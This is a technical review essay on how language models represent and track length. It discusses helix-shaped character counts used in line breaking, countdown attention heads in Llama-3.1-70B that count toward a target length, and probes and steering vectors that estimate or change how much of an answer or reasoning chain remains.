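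### Other targets work almost as well

The researchers then kept the adapter and the documents the same and changed the target, or the directions in which they imposed it.

| Target | Directions | Mean error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal helix | Three probes | 7.3 |
| The count as a plain number | Count probe | 7.9 |
| Circle | Cosine and sine probes | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced line | Count probe | 8.4 |
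| The model's own curve, enlarged | Three probes | 9.0 |
| The model's own curve, enlarged | First three principal components | 9.6 |
| Ideal helix | Three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix | First three principal components | 13.2 |
| No training | – | 13.5 |

Training the count probe to output the plain count gives 90 per cent of the helix's improvement. The remaining gap of 0.6 characters is larger than the variation between training runs, about 0.1, but no larger than the effect of the settings. When the researchers varied the size of the helix and the target for the spread, the better combinations gave errors between 6.7 and 7.3. They picked these settings for the helix and reused them for most of the other targets, which puts the alternatives at a disadvantage.

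The circle partly destroys the order of the counts, because with a period of 155, count 150 lies only 14 degrees from count 1. An error of 8.2 is still a large improvement, perhaps because the model can distinguish the start of a line from its end using other directions that the training did not change.

Even a helix in three random directions gives almost half the improvement, although there is no particular reason for later layers to use those directions. The most likely explanation is that the adapter can only reach its target, whichever directions it lies in, if the early layers count more accurately, and that the better count also appears in directions the model does use.

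The result for the principal components is the hardest to reconcile with a special role for the helix. The ablation showed that the model relies on these three directions, yet imposing an ideal helix there achieves almost nothing. The model's own curve does much better in the same place, and enlarging it further brings the error down to 7.8. Later layers may have adapted to that particular curve, so that they would interpret the point for count 42 on a different curve as some other count. In that case, a helix would have no advantage of its own.

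The ideal shape helps more on another task in the same paper. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers 36.3 per cent of questions such as "What month is four months after June?" when the number of months can be large. Training towards ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 raised this to 73.3 per cent, compared with 60.5 for evenly spaced lines and 45.9 for plain numbers. Circles suit arithmetic because a wave that repeats every ten steps encodes a number's last digit. The helix for line breaking doesn't repeat over 150 characters, so it is effectively a bent line with the counts in order.

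*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives more evidence that shape can matter. When researchers move a hidden state from one value to another along the model's own curve, the output changes much as it does in normal use. Moving it in a straight line takes it through regions where the model's hidden states don't normally fall, and the outputs become unnatural. The paper doesn't test line breaking, and its finding applies to whatever curve a model has, which need not be a helix.

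### Copying the cleaner helix back

A network can contain a perfect helix that has little effect on its output. The forum post *Can we teach a model to encode a semantic feature…* describes a small text classifier trained to encode whether a text was about a country. Three coordinates of its hidden state were reserved for this, and the distance of the point they defined from a helix indicated the kind of text. The coordinates separated the two kinds almost perfectly, but replacing them with those from a text of the other kind hardly changed the classifier's answer, because it was still using other parts of the hidden state. It came to depend on the helix only after further training.

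Todd and colleagues ran a similar check on line breaking. For each token, they took the three helix readings from the helix-trained model and patched them into the original model at layer 5. The error fell only from 13.5 characters to 12.9, about a tenth of the reduction the training had achieved. Patching in the readings from the ordinarily trained model also gave an error of 12.9.

The rest of the improvement must come from other changes to the hidden state, since replacing the whole state at layer 5 brings the error down to 7.3. These changes are spread across many directions. Patching only the 16 directions in which the two models differed most raised the error to 16.1, and patching 64 left it no better than before. Patching 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered only about two thirds of the improvement. The difference is more concentrated at layers 14 to 20, where patching 64 directions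 recovers as much.

In the months task, the researchers found that what improved outside the coordinates they trained was mainly the sum of the starting month and the number of months to add, which the model needs for its answer. They don't identify the equivalent for line breaking. It could be the line width. Haiku computes the width in much the same way as the count but stores it mostly in other directions, so an adapter that improved counting in Llama could improve both. Training a probe for the width at the line breaks, before and after the adapter, would show whether it does.

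### Why removing the helix readings does little

The researchers also removed the three probes' directions from the hidden states. On lines of up to 150 characters, this had little effect, although removing the three principal components had caused serious errors. A probe can read a quantity accurately from directions that hold only part of its representation, which may explain why the model depends on one version of the helix and not the other.

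Suppose that a hidden state has just two numbers,

(c + n, n)

where *c* is the count and *n* is something unrelated that averages zero, such as the kind of word. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first and reads *c* exactly. Removing the probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves

(c/2 + n, c/2 + n)

so half of the count survives, mixed with *n*. The averages for each count, in contrast, are (c, 0). PCA therefore finds the direction (1, 0), and removing that leaves only (0, n), with no trace of the count.

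The same effect could weaken the patching test. To correct the probe's reading from 38 to 42, patching would add 2 to the first number and subtract 2 from the second. A later layer that relied on the first number would get only half the correction. The 12.9 figure is therefore weaker evidence against the curve than it appears. Patching the three principal components would be a better test, but the researchers don't report doing this.

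The fit of 0.69 in the original model shows that probes can read the cosine, the sine and the count from the hidden states, but the evidence that the model itself arranges the counts in a helix has to come from PCA. The probes' readings could trace a perfect helix even if the hidden states formed no smooth curve. If every count had its own direction at right angles to all the others, one probe could read the cosine by giving each direction the right weight, and two more could read the sine and the count in the same way.

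### Beyond 150 characters

When the researchers extended the fit to counts from 20 to 300, its score fell to 0.18 in the original model and 0.34 in the helix-trained one. In the three probe coordinates, the curve does not make the second turn that a clock with a fixed period of 155 characters would make.

This fits the suspicion that the period of 155 mostly reflects the 150-character lines used to measure it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the probes were trained on counts of 20 to 150 and may not follow the same waves beyond that range. The helix's second turn could also lie in other directions.

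The helix training helped most on long lines with few earlier examples, even though no training line had more than 150 characters. Tokens on the longest lines fit the helix poorly even after training, so better wrapping there doesn't seem to require that shape. A more accurate count over the first 150 characters may be enough to prevent many of the very early breaks.

### A curve that forms as the model learns

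Studying a finished model doesn't reveal whether its curve formed before, during or after learning to wrap text. Chaudhari (2026), in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text of one fixed width and tracked how it represented the count during training. The model learned the task abruptly, and its representations of the counts became ordered along a one-dimensional curve at the same time.

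Chaudhari also repeated the ablation at different stages of training. Early on, removing the dimensions that hold the count made no difference, as expected, since the model couldn't yet wrap text. As the curve took shape, the same ablation raised the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict line breaks, which shows that the model was coming to depend on these dimensions.

The transition looks like an escape from a saddle point, a place where the loss is almost flat but slopes away in at least one direction. During the transition, the attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards in one direction. Starting from smaller weights delayed the transition, probably because attention multiplies queries by keys, so adjusting either has little effect while both are close to zero.

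All of this concerns an ordered curve, which may be all the task requires. With one fixed width, the model only has to check whether the count plus the length of the next word exceeds a constant, and a weighted sum can do that even if the counts lie on a straight line. Haiku has to compare the count with a width that changes from text to text, and a curved code helps with that comparison. Training the same small transformer on text of many widths would show whether the curve bends further when the model has to make this comparison.

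## Counting down to a target length in Llama-3.1-70B

Models also have to stop at a set length in tasks other than wrapping text. Dunefsky and colleagues studied several of these tasks in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer open model from Meta. They began with requests such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." The user states the target length here, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku has to infer the line width when wrapping text. Llama still has to track how many words are left and construct the sentence so that "telescope" can come last.

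Llama-3.1-70B is good at writing sentences of a requested length. When asked for fewer than 11 words, it nearly always writes exactly the right number. Its errors grow slowly for longer sentences, and at 24 words the median error is less than four words.

### Where the model keeps the target length

To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers patched hidden states between prompts with different target lengths. Suppose the model answers a request for 8 words with "She watched the distant comet through her telescope", and a request for 12 words with "She watched the distant comet through her old but still reliable telescope". The researchers would cut off the longer answer after "her" and replace one hidden state in the 12-word prompt with the corresponding one from the 8-word prompt. If the model then predicts "telescope" next, the replaced state must have carried the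 target length. The researchers used only pairs of answers that were identical up to the cut, so that either continuation would make sense.

They made this replacement at every layer, once at the number and once at the token after it, "-word". At "-word", the replacement starts to work at around layer 4, presumably because attention has copied the number there by then. It works until layer 18 and then has almost no effect.

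The heads of layer 18 must read the length from this token. A replacement just before layer 18 works, so the model doesn't need anything that earlier layers read from the token. A replacement after layer 18 fails, which means later layers don't get the length from it.

### Three countdown heads

Layer 18 has 64 attention heads. For each of them, Dunefsky and colleagues measured the size of the vector that the head carries from "-word" to each word of the answer:

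contribution = attention weight × (output matrix · value vector at "-word")

The value vector is the information a head can copy from a token. Only heads 24, 28 and 30 have contributions clearly above zero. Head 28 is strongest early in the sentence and then fades, head 24 becomes active around the middle, and head 30 is strongest at the end. Their combined contribution rises smoothly and peaks just before the target length, so the researchers call them countdown heads.

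Within one prompt, the hidden state at "-word" stays the same while the answer grows, so the part in brackets is constant and only the attention weight can change. The rise towards the end of the sentence means that each new word's query matches the key at "-word" increasingly well, at least for heads 24 and 30.

The three heads also share that key. To save memory, Llama-3.1-70B computes one key and one value for every group of eight heads, and heads 24 to 31 form such a group. Three heads picked at random from the layer would have about a 1 in 93 chance of falling into the same group. The model has probably learned one code for the target length and three ways of comparing a position with it. If the heads respond at different points in the sentence, the difference must come from their queries.

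It is less clear whether the heads respond to the number of words left or to the fraction of the sentence completed. The researchers plotted the contributions against the fraction and report a consistent pattern across target lengths. But a head that responds most strongly when three words remain should peak at 70 per cent of a 10-word sentence and at 85 per cent of a 20-word sentence. If a head peaks at the same fraction for all lengths, it is responding to the fraction completed rather than the number of words left.

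The same kind of dot product could track either the difference between position and target length or their ratio. It depends on the difference if the model spaces counts evenly around a circle, and on the ratio if the model places each number *n* at an angle proportional to log *n*. Haiku's representation of character count lies somewhere between these two cases, because its features cover wider ranges at higher counts. Plotting each head's response against the number of words left, separately for each target length, would show which description suits Llama better.

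Dunefsky and colleagues' evidence for the three heads is a process of elimination. Layer 18 must read the length from "-word", and no other head there takes much from that token. This is fairly convincing, but later layers may not use even a large contribution, and the study did not remove the three heads to see whether the sentences then came out at the wrong length. An earlier study, *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), did intervene on attention outputs in the lower layers of language models. Scaling certain units in those outputs changed the length of the text without making it less informative, according to human judges. This makes it more plausible that such heads control length, but it does not test these three.

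### Lengths that the prompt doesn't state

In many texts, a model has to infer the target length from what came before. To study this, Dunefsky and colleagues used prompts that contain several strings of equal length. Some were random strings enclosed in backticks and written in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Others were DNA sequences between the markers "5'-" and "-3'".

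Random strings make a good test because their characters give no hint of when the string should end, whereas grammar and meaning make the end of a sentence easier to guess.

The researchers suspected that the model stores the length of each string at its closing delimiter. They tested this with base64 strings in four steps:

1. They wrote a prompt with two strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third string of the same length.
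2. They wrote a second prompt with two strings of between 10 and 24 characters.
3. They ran the model on the first prompt, but replaced all hidden states at its first two closing delimiters with those from the second prompt.
4. They recorded the first character of the third string after which the model considered a closing delimiter the most likely next token.

There are five runs for each pair of lengths, 225 in total. If the length is stored at the delimiters, the model should try to close the third string after 10 to 24 characters, even though the two strings in the prompt are still at least 30 characters long.

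That is roughly what happened. With the replacement, the predicted lengths were nearly as close to the shorter target as when the model saw the shorter strings. Without the replacement, they were usually much further off. The gap between the two lengths ranges from 6 characters (30 against 24) to 40 (50 against 10), so some pairs are much harder tests than others.

The two long strings were still in the prompt, so the model could in principle have counted their characters again, but it evidently relied on the delimiters instead. The experiment doesn't show how the delimiters' hidden states represent the length, because the researchers replaced those states entirely.

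### Converting words into characters

Dunefsky and colleagues next tested whether the model encodes stated and inferred lengths the same way. They recorded the key that the three countdown heads share at the closing delimiters of base64 and DNA strings, and at "-word" in requests for sentences of various lengths. They then compared the keys from different types of prompt by cosine similarity.

Since the lengths are in different units, the key for 12 words need not resemble the key for 12 characters. Suppose that it is most similar to the key for a base64 string of 30 characters. The conversion factor is then 2.5, and the key for 8 words should be most similar to the key for 20 characters. In general, a shared code predicts

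best-matching length in prompt type B = *m* × length in prompt type A

with one constant *m* for each pair of prompt types. The results fit straight lines well, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97. If the lengths covered a range of 40 units evenly, the typical deviation from the line would be about 3 units at 0.93 and 2 units at 0.97. The match is therefore good but not exact.

The common unit may be the token. Dunefsky and colleagues describe these tasks as tracking how many tokens remain, and the conversion factors could reflect how many tokens a word, a base64 character or a piece of DNA takes. To test this, one could compare base64 strings with the same number of characters but different numbers of tokens. If their keys varied with the number of tokens, the heads would be counting tokens. That would differ from Haiku, since a token count is too crude for wrapping text.

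These comparisons are observational. A stronger test would copy the key for a length from one type of prompt into another. If the key for 12 words is interchangeable with the key for 30 characters, copying the 12-word key to the closing delimiters of a base64 prompt should make the next string end after about 30 characters.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026) did an experiment of this kind in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They copied part of the hidden state from the sum "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months and checked whether the model answered "February", since 14 wraps around to the second month. Across months, weekdays and hours, the model gave the predicted answer in at least 40 per cent of cases. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into a sum could make the model answer 14. These results show that the model can use one task's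 code in another, which finding similar vectors in both tasks would not be enough to show.

### Where the two curves meet

To see how the heads compare position and length, Dunefsky and colleagues again used base64 strings, now 5 to 49 characters long. They recorded the shared key at the closing delimiter of the second string and each head's query at every position in the third. The keys and queries form similar curves along their first three principal components. A query at position 20 lies near the key for a length of 20.

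The cosine similarities agree with the plot. For heads 24 and 30, they are highest roughly where position equals length. Head 28 matches early positions with longer lengths, as expected of a head that responds earlier in the sentence. Away from the best match, the similarity falls and then rises slightly again, like the ripples in Haiku's character count. The researchers show these similarities as heat maps and don't give a peak value.

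Before computing them, they subtracted the average key from every key and the average query from every query. This makes the pattern easier to see, because a large component common to all the vectors would otherwise hide it. However, the model's attention uses the full vectors. Write a key as k̄ + k′ and a query as q̄ + q′, where k̄ and q̄ are the averages. The score is then

(q̄ + q′) · (k̄ + k′) = q̄·k̄ + q̄·k′ + q′·k̄ + q′·k′

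Only the last term compares a particular position with a particular length, and the heat maps show its direction. The third term, q′·k̄, depends on position alone. If it were large, a head would attend more to the delimiter late in a string, whatever the target length. The patching results show that the target length affects the model, but they don't show how much of each head's attention comes from the comparison.

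Llama's rotary encoding also makes the attention score depend on the number of tokens between query and key. In the base64 prompts, the number of tokens since the last closing delimiter equals the token position within the third string plus a constant. A head could therefore count down even if its query contained no record of position. The key for each length would only have to point in a direction that the rotation aligns with the query after the right number of tokens.

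Dunefsky and colleagues don't say whether they recorded the queries before or after this rotation. If they recorded them before, the curve reflects a position the model has computed in its hidden states. If they recorded them after, the rotation may have produced part of the curve. Adding a few words of filler between the second and third strings would help distinguish these explanations, because a head that relied on the distance from the delimiter would then predict the end of the third string too early.

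### From tweets to ASCII tables

The researchers then searched ordinary text for other uses of the heads. For a chosen distance from the end of a sentence, such as two words, they averaged layer 18's attention output at that distance over many answers to their sentence task. They then subtracted the average output at all other positions to get a direction that should indicate "two words to go". They applied these directions to 10,000 text samples from the Pile and 5,000 conversations from the LMSYS-1M chat dataset, and collected passages where the score was at least 1.0. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and labelled the passages, and the researchers selected the ones they found interesting.

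The selection is varied:

- Tweets quoted in news articles, where the score is high on the last tokens. Most tweets may have at most 280 characters, but nothing in the article marks where the tweet begins.
- SHA-256 hashes, which always have 64 hexadecimal characters.
- A list of simulated coin tosses, whose length the chatbot had itself announced earlier in its answer.
- A number rounded to about 15 digits, where Llama seems to track how many three-digit tokens remain.
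- A poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. The score is highest at the line break after the second line and negative at the one after the first.
- ASCII tables, where spaces pad every cell in a column to the same width.
- DNA sequences of equal length. This example gave the researchers the idea for their experiments with repeated strings.

The tables come closest to wrapped text, because the model has to infer a width in characters from an earlier row. Tweets are weaker evidence because a tweet may stop anywhere below the limit, and a link or its author's name can also suggest that it is about to end.

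The researchers chose the examples by hand and don't say how many high-scoring passages had nothing to do with length, so the list shows a range of possible uses but not how specific the signal is to length. The directions also come from the output of all the heads in layer 18, so heads other than the three countdown heads may have produced some of the scores. Removing the three heads and checking whether the model's predictions get worse at the ends of hashes and table cells would test both points, but the researchers ran such causal tests only on requested sentences and base64 strings.

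Components active in many tasks may also do something quite general. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks that matter most for each of six tasks in five models. With one search method, removing a task's own components lowered its accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, most of the shared components were MLP blocks, and the few shared heads had general-purpose roles.

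The countdown heads are a more specific finding than this kind of overlap because their activity changes with the distance to a target in at least two kinds of task. But the wider list would look much the same if layer 18 signalled only that some unit of text was about to end. Other measurements, such as those of the number of tokens left in a whole answer in *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026), do not show whether these heads contribute to that estimate.

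### Is this the mechanism found in Claude 3.5 Haiku?

Dunefsky and colleagues say that Llama's countdown heads use an "identical motif" to the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they take as evidence that the motif is universal across models. Both models store the target length at a token that closes the previous line or string. Their attention heads compare a rippled curve for the current position with a rippled curve for the target length. In both models, about three heads in a layer cover different stretches of the approach to the end.

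The table sets out the differences.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Wrapping text | Writing sentences of a given length, closing repeated strings |
| Unit | Characters | Words, characters or DNA units, perhaps all converted to tokens |
| Source of the target length | Earlier lines | The user's request or earlier strings |
| Range tested | Widths of 15 to 150 | Strings of 5 to 49 in the geometric analysis |
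| Location of the heads | Sets of about three in several layers | Three heads in layer 18 of 80 |
| Best match between the curves | Position slightly below length in the main example | Position about equal to length in two heads; slightly skewed in the third, where early positions match longer lengths |
| Vectors compared | Classifier vectors multiplied by the head's matrices | Recorded keys and queries, minus their averages |
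| Similarity before the head acts | At most about 0.25 | Not reported |
| Comparison with a random head | Yes | Not reported |
| Values changed by intervention | Position and remaining distance | Target length |

Some of these differences matter little. The offset does not clearly separate the models, because Gurnee and colleagues also found a head in Haiku that matches counts with equal widths. The relative depths are also similar. Layer 18 is a little less than a quarter of the way through Llama, and the features that Haiku's boundary heads activate appear about a third of the way through.

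More seriously, the researchers show that the curves match inside Llama's heads, but they did not measure whether the curves already matched before the heads act. In Haiku, the core of the proposed mechanism is that the boundary head rotates one curve onto the other. If Llama's hidden states already held position and length in the same directions, its heads would have little to rotate.

Some of the similarities are also less informative than others. The closing token is a convenient place for any model that reads from left to right to store a length, because it is the first token at which the whole string is complete. Ripples are also common. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found them, along with a baseball-seam curve, in the codes for row and column numbers in Markdown tables, but they did not show that the model compares those numbers with a target.

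The match between the curves partly restates the head's behaviour. The dot product of queries and keys determines attention, so if a head attends most strongly to the delimiter when position equals length, its queries and keys must match best there. The plots also show that the model compares position and length using smooth curves, with neighbouring lengths close together, rather than a separate detector for each length.

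The geometry of a model's representations can suggest the wrong computation. By intervening on the sum, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 much as it adds ordinary numbers, and only afterwards converts 14 into February. The model also represents the months on a circle, which on its own might suggest that it finds the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

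Dunefsky and colleagues have a reasonable reply to much of this. They claim that the models share a motif, not the same circuit, and a general motif should appear with different tasks, units and layers. Repeating the line-breaking task would have been a less ambitious test of generality. They also have more evidence than similar-looking curves, because their patching experiments show that Llama uses the length stored at the closing delimiter.

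Two studies of line breaking in other models may offer some support for the motif, but neither looked for heads that compare the character count with the line width, which is the part in dispute. T-Tech found ordered curves for the count in several open model families, and *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* showed that Llama-3.1-8B depends on the dimensions that contain its curve.

The task and the model changed together, so it is hard to tell which explains differences such as the offset or the unit. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) kept the tasks the same and identified a subcircuit for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months in both GPT-2 Small and Llama-2-7B.

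The two papers are not independent either. Wes Gurnee and Emmanuel Ameisen led the work on Haiku and wrote the Llama paper with one other person. They know the original mechanism well, which helps them recognise it elsewhere, but they also knew what they hoped to find. A group without that expectation might have described the same heads differently.

The evidence so far supports the view that both models compare position with length in a similar way, but the rotation in Llama is untested, so calling the methods identical would go too far. Anyone can run the most direct test, since Llama's weights are public. It would run Llama on text wrapped at many widths and record the shared key at the line breaks and the three heads' queries along each line. If the countdown heads compare widths with character counts on this text, and removing them disrupts the line breaks, the two models would be using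 the same kind of comparison on the same task. The reverse test, asking Haiku for a ten-word sentence and observing its boundary heads, requires access that only Anthropic has.

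## How far along an answer or a chain of reasoning is

Llama's countdown heads track the distance to a length that the user or earlier text has set, but most answers have no such target. In one GSM8K problem, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting, and the task is to find what she earned for 50 minutes. A model could answer in one line or ten. The answer ends when the model produces a special end token, so the remaining distance depends on words that the model hasn't generated yet.

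When a string must end at 40 characters, every position in it has one correct remaining distance. A free answer has no fixed length, so the hidden state can hold at most a forecast of how much remains. A probe may also predict the remaining length without any such forecast, by picking up something correlated with it, such as the difficulty of the question or whether the model is still setting up the problem or already stating the result.

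### Predicting length before the first word

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features of a response can be predicted from a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The study covered four chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B) and their base versions, which have had no chat training. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer.

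In the chat models, the probes' predictions correlated strongly with the length of the response and, on maths problems, with the number of reasoning steps. The correlations were weaker in the base models. They remained positive when the researchers trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, although accuracy fell. Prompting the models to estimate the length of their responses worked much less well. The base models' estimates had almost no relation to the real length, and most chat models' estimates were only slightly better.

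These correlations don't show how well the prompt's wording alone predicts the answer's length. A person could guess that a question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem calls for a longer answer than a question about a date. Dong and colleagues also added responses cut off partway to their data. If the test set included these, some of the accuracy came from hidden states inside the response, where the end may be obviously close.

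Merzouk and colleagues compared their probes with simpler predictors. On GSM8K, always guessing the median length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers gives an average error of 58.7 tokens. A regression on only the prompt's length and words lowers the error to 50.5 tokens, and a linear probe at the end of the prompt lowers it to 42.3. The prompt's length and wording therefore account for about half of the probe's advantage over the median.

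No predictor could get its error close to zero, because the model samples its words at random. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question, the lengths typically differed from that question's median by 30 to 35 tokens. The probe's error is not much larger.

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A linear probe on the question alone could predict the number of reasoning tokens. Most of the models tested belong to the Qwen family.

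### Revising the estimate along the way

Merzouk and colleagues trained a second probe to estimate the remaining length at every token of the answer. They compared it with a countdown, which takes the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token. If the model's state contained nothing new after the prompt, the second probe should do no better than the countdown. The table gives the average error on GSM8K, in tokens.

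| Model | Median guess | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 124.3 | 94.5 | 76.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 82.9 | 66.9 |

Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the second probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, roughly tied in two and lost in five. Hidden states within an answer therefore usually contain further information about the remaining length. Some of this information may simply come from the text already written. For example, once a model has written "so the answer is", the end is near regardless of the length planned at the start.

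Two of the datasets show how a probe can succeed without a forecast. In them, the models count up to a number no larger than 300, or count down from it. In a countdown, the current number is the number of steps left, so the probe only has to read it. Llama's countdown probe missed by 4 tokens on average on countdowns, but by 184 when the model was counting up, where always guessing the median would have missed by 118. A probe that reported only the current number would miss by about 200 tokens when the model was counting up (at two tokens per number), because the current number rises as the number of steps left falls.

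Probes trained on ordinary questions carried over to new datasets better than probes trained on counting. They beat the new dataset's median guess in 29 of 44 pairings, compared with 2 of 28. A probe can fail this test even if it ranks positions correctly, because its estimates may all be far too high or too low. Both Merzouk and colleagues and Dong and colleagues fitted their probes to one model at a time, so their results show that several models hold information about length, but not that they hold it in the same form.

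The probe's estimate of the remaining length can also rise. In Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K problems, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appears 55 times. The estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at these words and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere. The model might be revising its forecast when it finds a mistake, or the probe might have learned that "Wait" tends to come well before the end. Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish these explanations. One could check whether the estimate rises more at the occurrences of "Wait" that have more tokens after them.

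### Progress as a fraction

Other researchers measure how much of a chain of reasoning is complete. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, studied two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They labelled token *j* of a chain of *N* tokens with its relative position:

progress = j / N

Each model answered 30 problems from GSM8K and 30 from MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, five times each. A linear probe on the last layer predicted progress about as well as a small nonlinear network. A recurrent network did better, since it reads the hidden states in order and retains information from earlier ones. After training on MATH-500, it lost only a little accuracy on GSM8K. The estimate of progress often dropped when the model started to check its work by another method, which resembles the jumps at "Wait".

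However, a predictor can score well on such labels using token position alone, without any information about the reasoning. Suppose that half of all chains have 1,000 tokens and the other half 2,000. At token 500, the progress is either 50 or 25 per cent, so the best prediction from position alone is 37.5. Beyond token 1,000, only the long chains remain, so the predictions are exact. The R² over all tokens is about 0.83. Earlier experiments showed that transformers can compute token position from the causal mask alone.

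Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, give the same warning about their own probes. They divided each chain into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict the part. In Qwen3-4B, the best probe was right 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Its accuracy fell to 21.2 per cent on chains of more than 16,000 tokens, which it had not seen in training. In the smaller DeepScaleR-1.5B, the best probe's accuracy fell from 30.7 to 13.1 per cent. A probe that relied on token position and typical length would also become less accurate on these longer chains, but probes often do worse on unfamiliar data for other reasons.

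Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also let the models continue the same partial chain several times. If a model has written 1,000 tokens, and one continuation adds 500 while another adds 3,000, token 1,000 lies at 67 per cent of the first chain and 25 per cent of the second. Its hidden state is the same in both, so no probe could be right about both. They therefore define progress by the expected length of the continuation, which a model could in principle estimate.

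A probe might instead detect the stage of the work, such as setting up, calculating or checking. Gupta and Kumar, in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, found that hidden states in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B shifted only weakly between stages across 997 chains, by about 0.3 standard deviations along one principal component. The stage would be easy to detect if the states jumped from one region to another, but a gradual drift over the course of the work could still help a probe.

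### Making chains longer or shorter

If a model uses its estimate of the remaining length, changing the estimate should change when it stops. Merzouk and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states along the probe's direction at layer 24 while it answered GSM8K problems. A shift one way raised the average answer length from 227 to 283 tokens, and an equal shift the other way lowered it to 155. They didn't try random directions for comparison. At layer 8, a shift that should have lengthened the answers shortened them.

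Eisenstadt and colleagues shifted the hidden state along their progress vector so that it indicated more progress. With a limit of 512 tokens, the Qwen-based model then solved 100 MATH-500 problems instead of 36. With 2,048 tokens, it solved 284 instead of 278. Simply asking for a concise answer raised the number to 316. They conclude that the vector is an active control signal in the model's computation.

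The design of the experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The researchers made the shift after the last attention layer, where only the final step that scores the next word can read it. If *W* is the matrix that turns the hidden state into scores, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

W(h + αθ) = Wh + αWθ

The second term is the same at every token, so the shift gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty. A bonus for the marker that ends the reasoning, or a penalty for "Wait", would shorten the chain even if no earlier part of the model tracked progress. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* also finds vectors that control the length of reasoning, and suggests that they may work by changing the end marker's score.

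Steering could also shorten a model's output by changing its style of reasoning, without affecting any representation of how much is left. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, for example, describes a direction that moves a model between slow, deliberate reasoning and a faster kind.

### The Progress Helix

Rufail, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about shape in *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models*. They applied PCA and Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into waves, to hidden states from Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen working on GSM8K and an artificial arithmetic task. They report that the hidden states follow a helix that completes exactly one revolution over each chain of reasoning, and that the helix's main wave gets stronger from layer to layer. If so, the angle along the helix would give the fraction of the chain completed in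 all three model families. The published abstract gives no effect sizes or control experiments.

One revolution per chain may simply follow from measuring each chain over its own length. For a chain of *N* tokens, Fourier analysis uses waves of the form

cos(2πkj/N) and sin(2πkj/N), with k = 1, 2, 3, …

Rufail and colleagues found that the dominant wave is the one with *k* = 1, which completes one cycle whether the chain has 200 tokens or 2,000. But this wave also dominates in signals that don't rotate. If a value rises in a straight line from the first token to the last, wave *k* accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61 per cent for *k* = 1 and 15 per cent for *k* = 2. The principal components of a long random walk are also sinusoids, and the *k* = 1 wave accounts for 72 per cent of the first component and all of the second. Any hidden state that drifts gradually through the text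 would give much the same result in every model family.

The abstract doesn't make clear whether the single revolution describes the curve itself or only the fitted wave. A full turn of the curve would be more informative, since a random walk's arc turns only 233 degrees around its average. The researchers could test whether the angle tracks progress by fixing the PCA directions on one set of chains and plotting the angles of new chains against the token number. At token 100, a chain of 200 tokens should have made half a turn and a chain of 800 tokens an eighth of a turn. If both were at the same angle, the curve would be tracking token position. Two continuations of the same partial chain would be a harder test, because the curve would have to speed up in the shorter one and slow down in the longer one.

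Rufail and colleagues also report three interventions. In the first, they replaced the natural curve with an artificial helix that turns at constant speed, and the model's reasoning collapsed. They infer that the same dimensions also hold information about numbers. This result doesn't depend on how they measured the revolution, but it doesn't support the idea that the curve tracks progress, because the model may need only the number information in those dimensions.

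They then ablated the attention heads that contribute most to the *k* = 1 wave, and the outputs became significantly longer. The objection about normalisation doesn't apply to this result, because output length is a behaviour, however the researchers chose the heads. But many kinds of damage can make a model's outputs longer. When Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama strongly towards shorter answers at layer 16, a quarter of the answers reached the 1,024-token limit. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that moderate steering lengthens or shortens reasoning with little loss of accuracy, while strong steering causes repetitive loops. Ablating the same number of other heads, and checking the longer outputs for loops, would show whether the effect is specific.

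In the third intervention, the researchers projected the hidden states onto a helix scaled by a speed factor γ. This let them control the length of the output, and accuracy was highest at γ = 0.85. This intervention provides the best evidence of the three, because a graded change in the proposed variable produced a graded change in behaviour. The result is also puzzling, because substituting a helix destroyed the reasoning in the first intervention but improved it here. Perhaps the rescaled helix preserves the information about numbers that the constant-speed helix erased.

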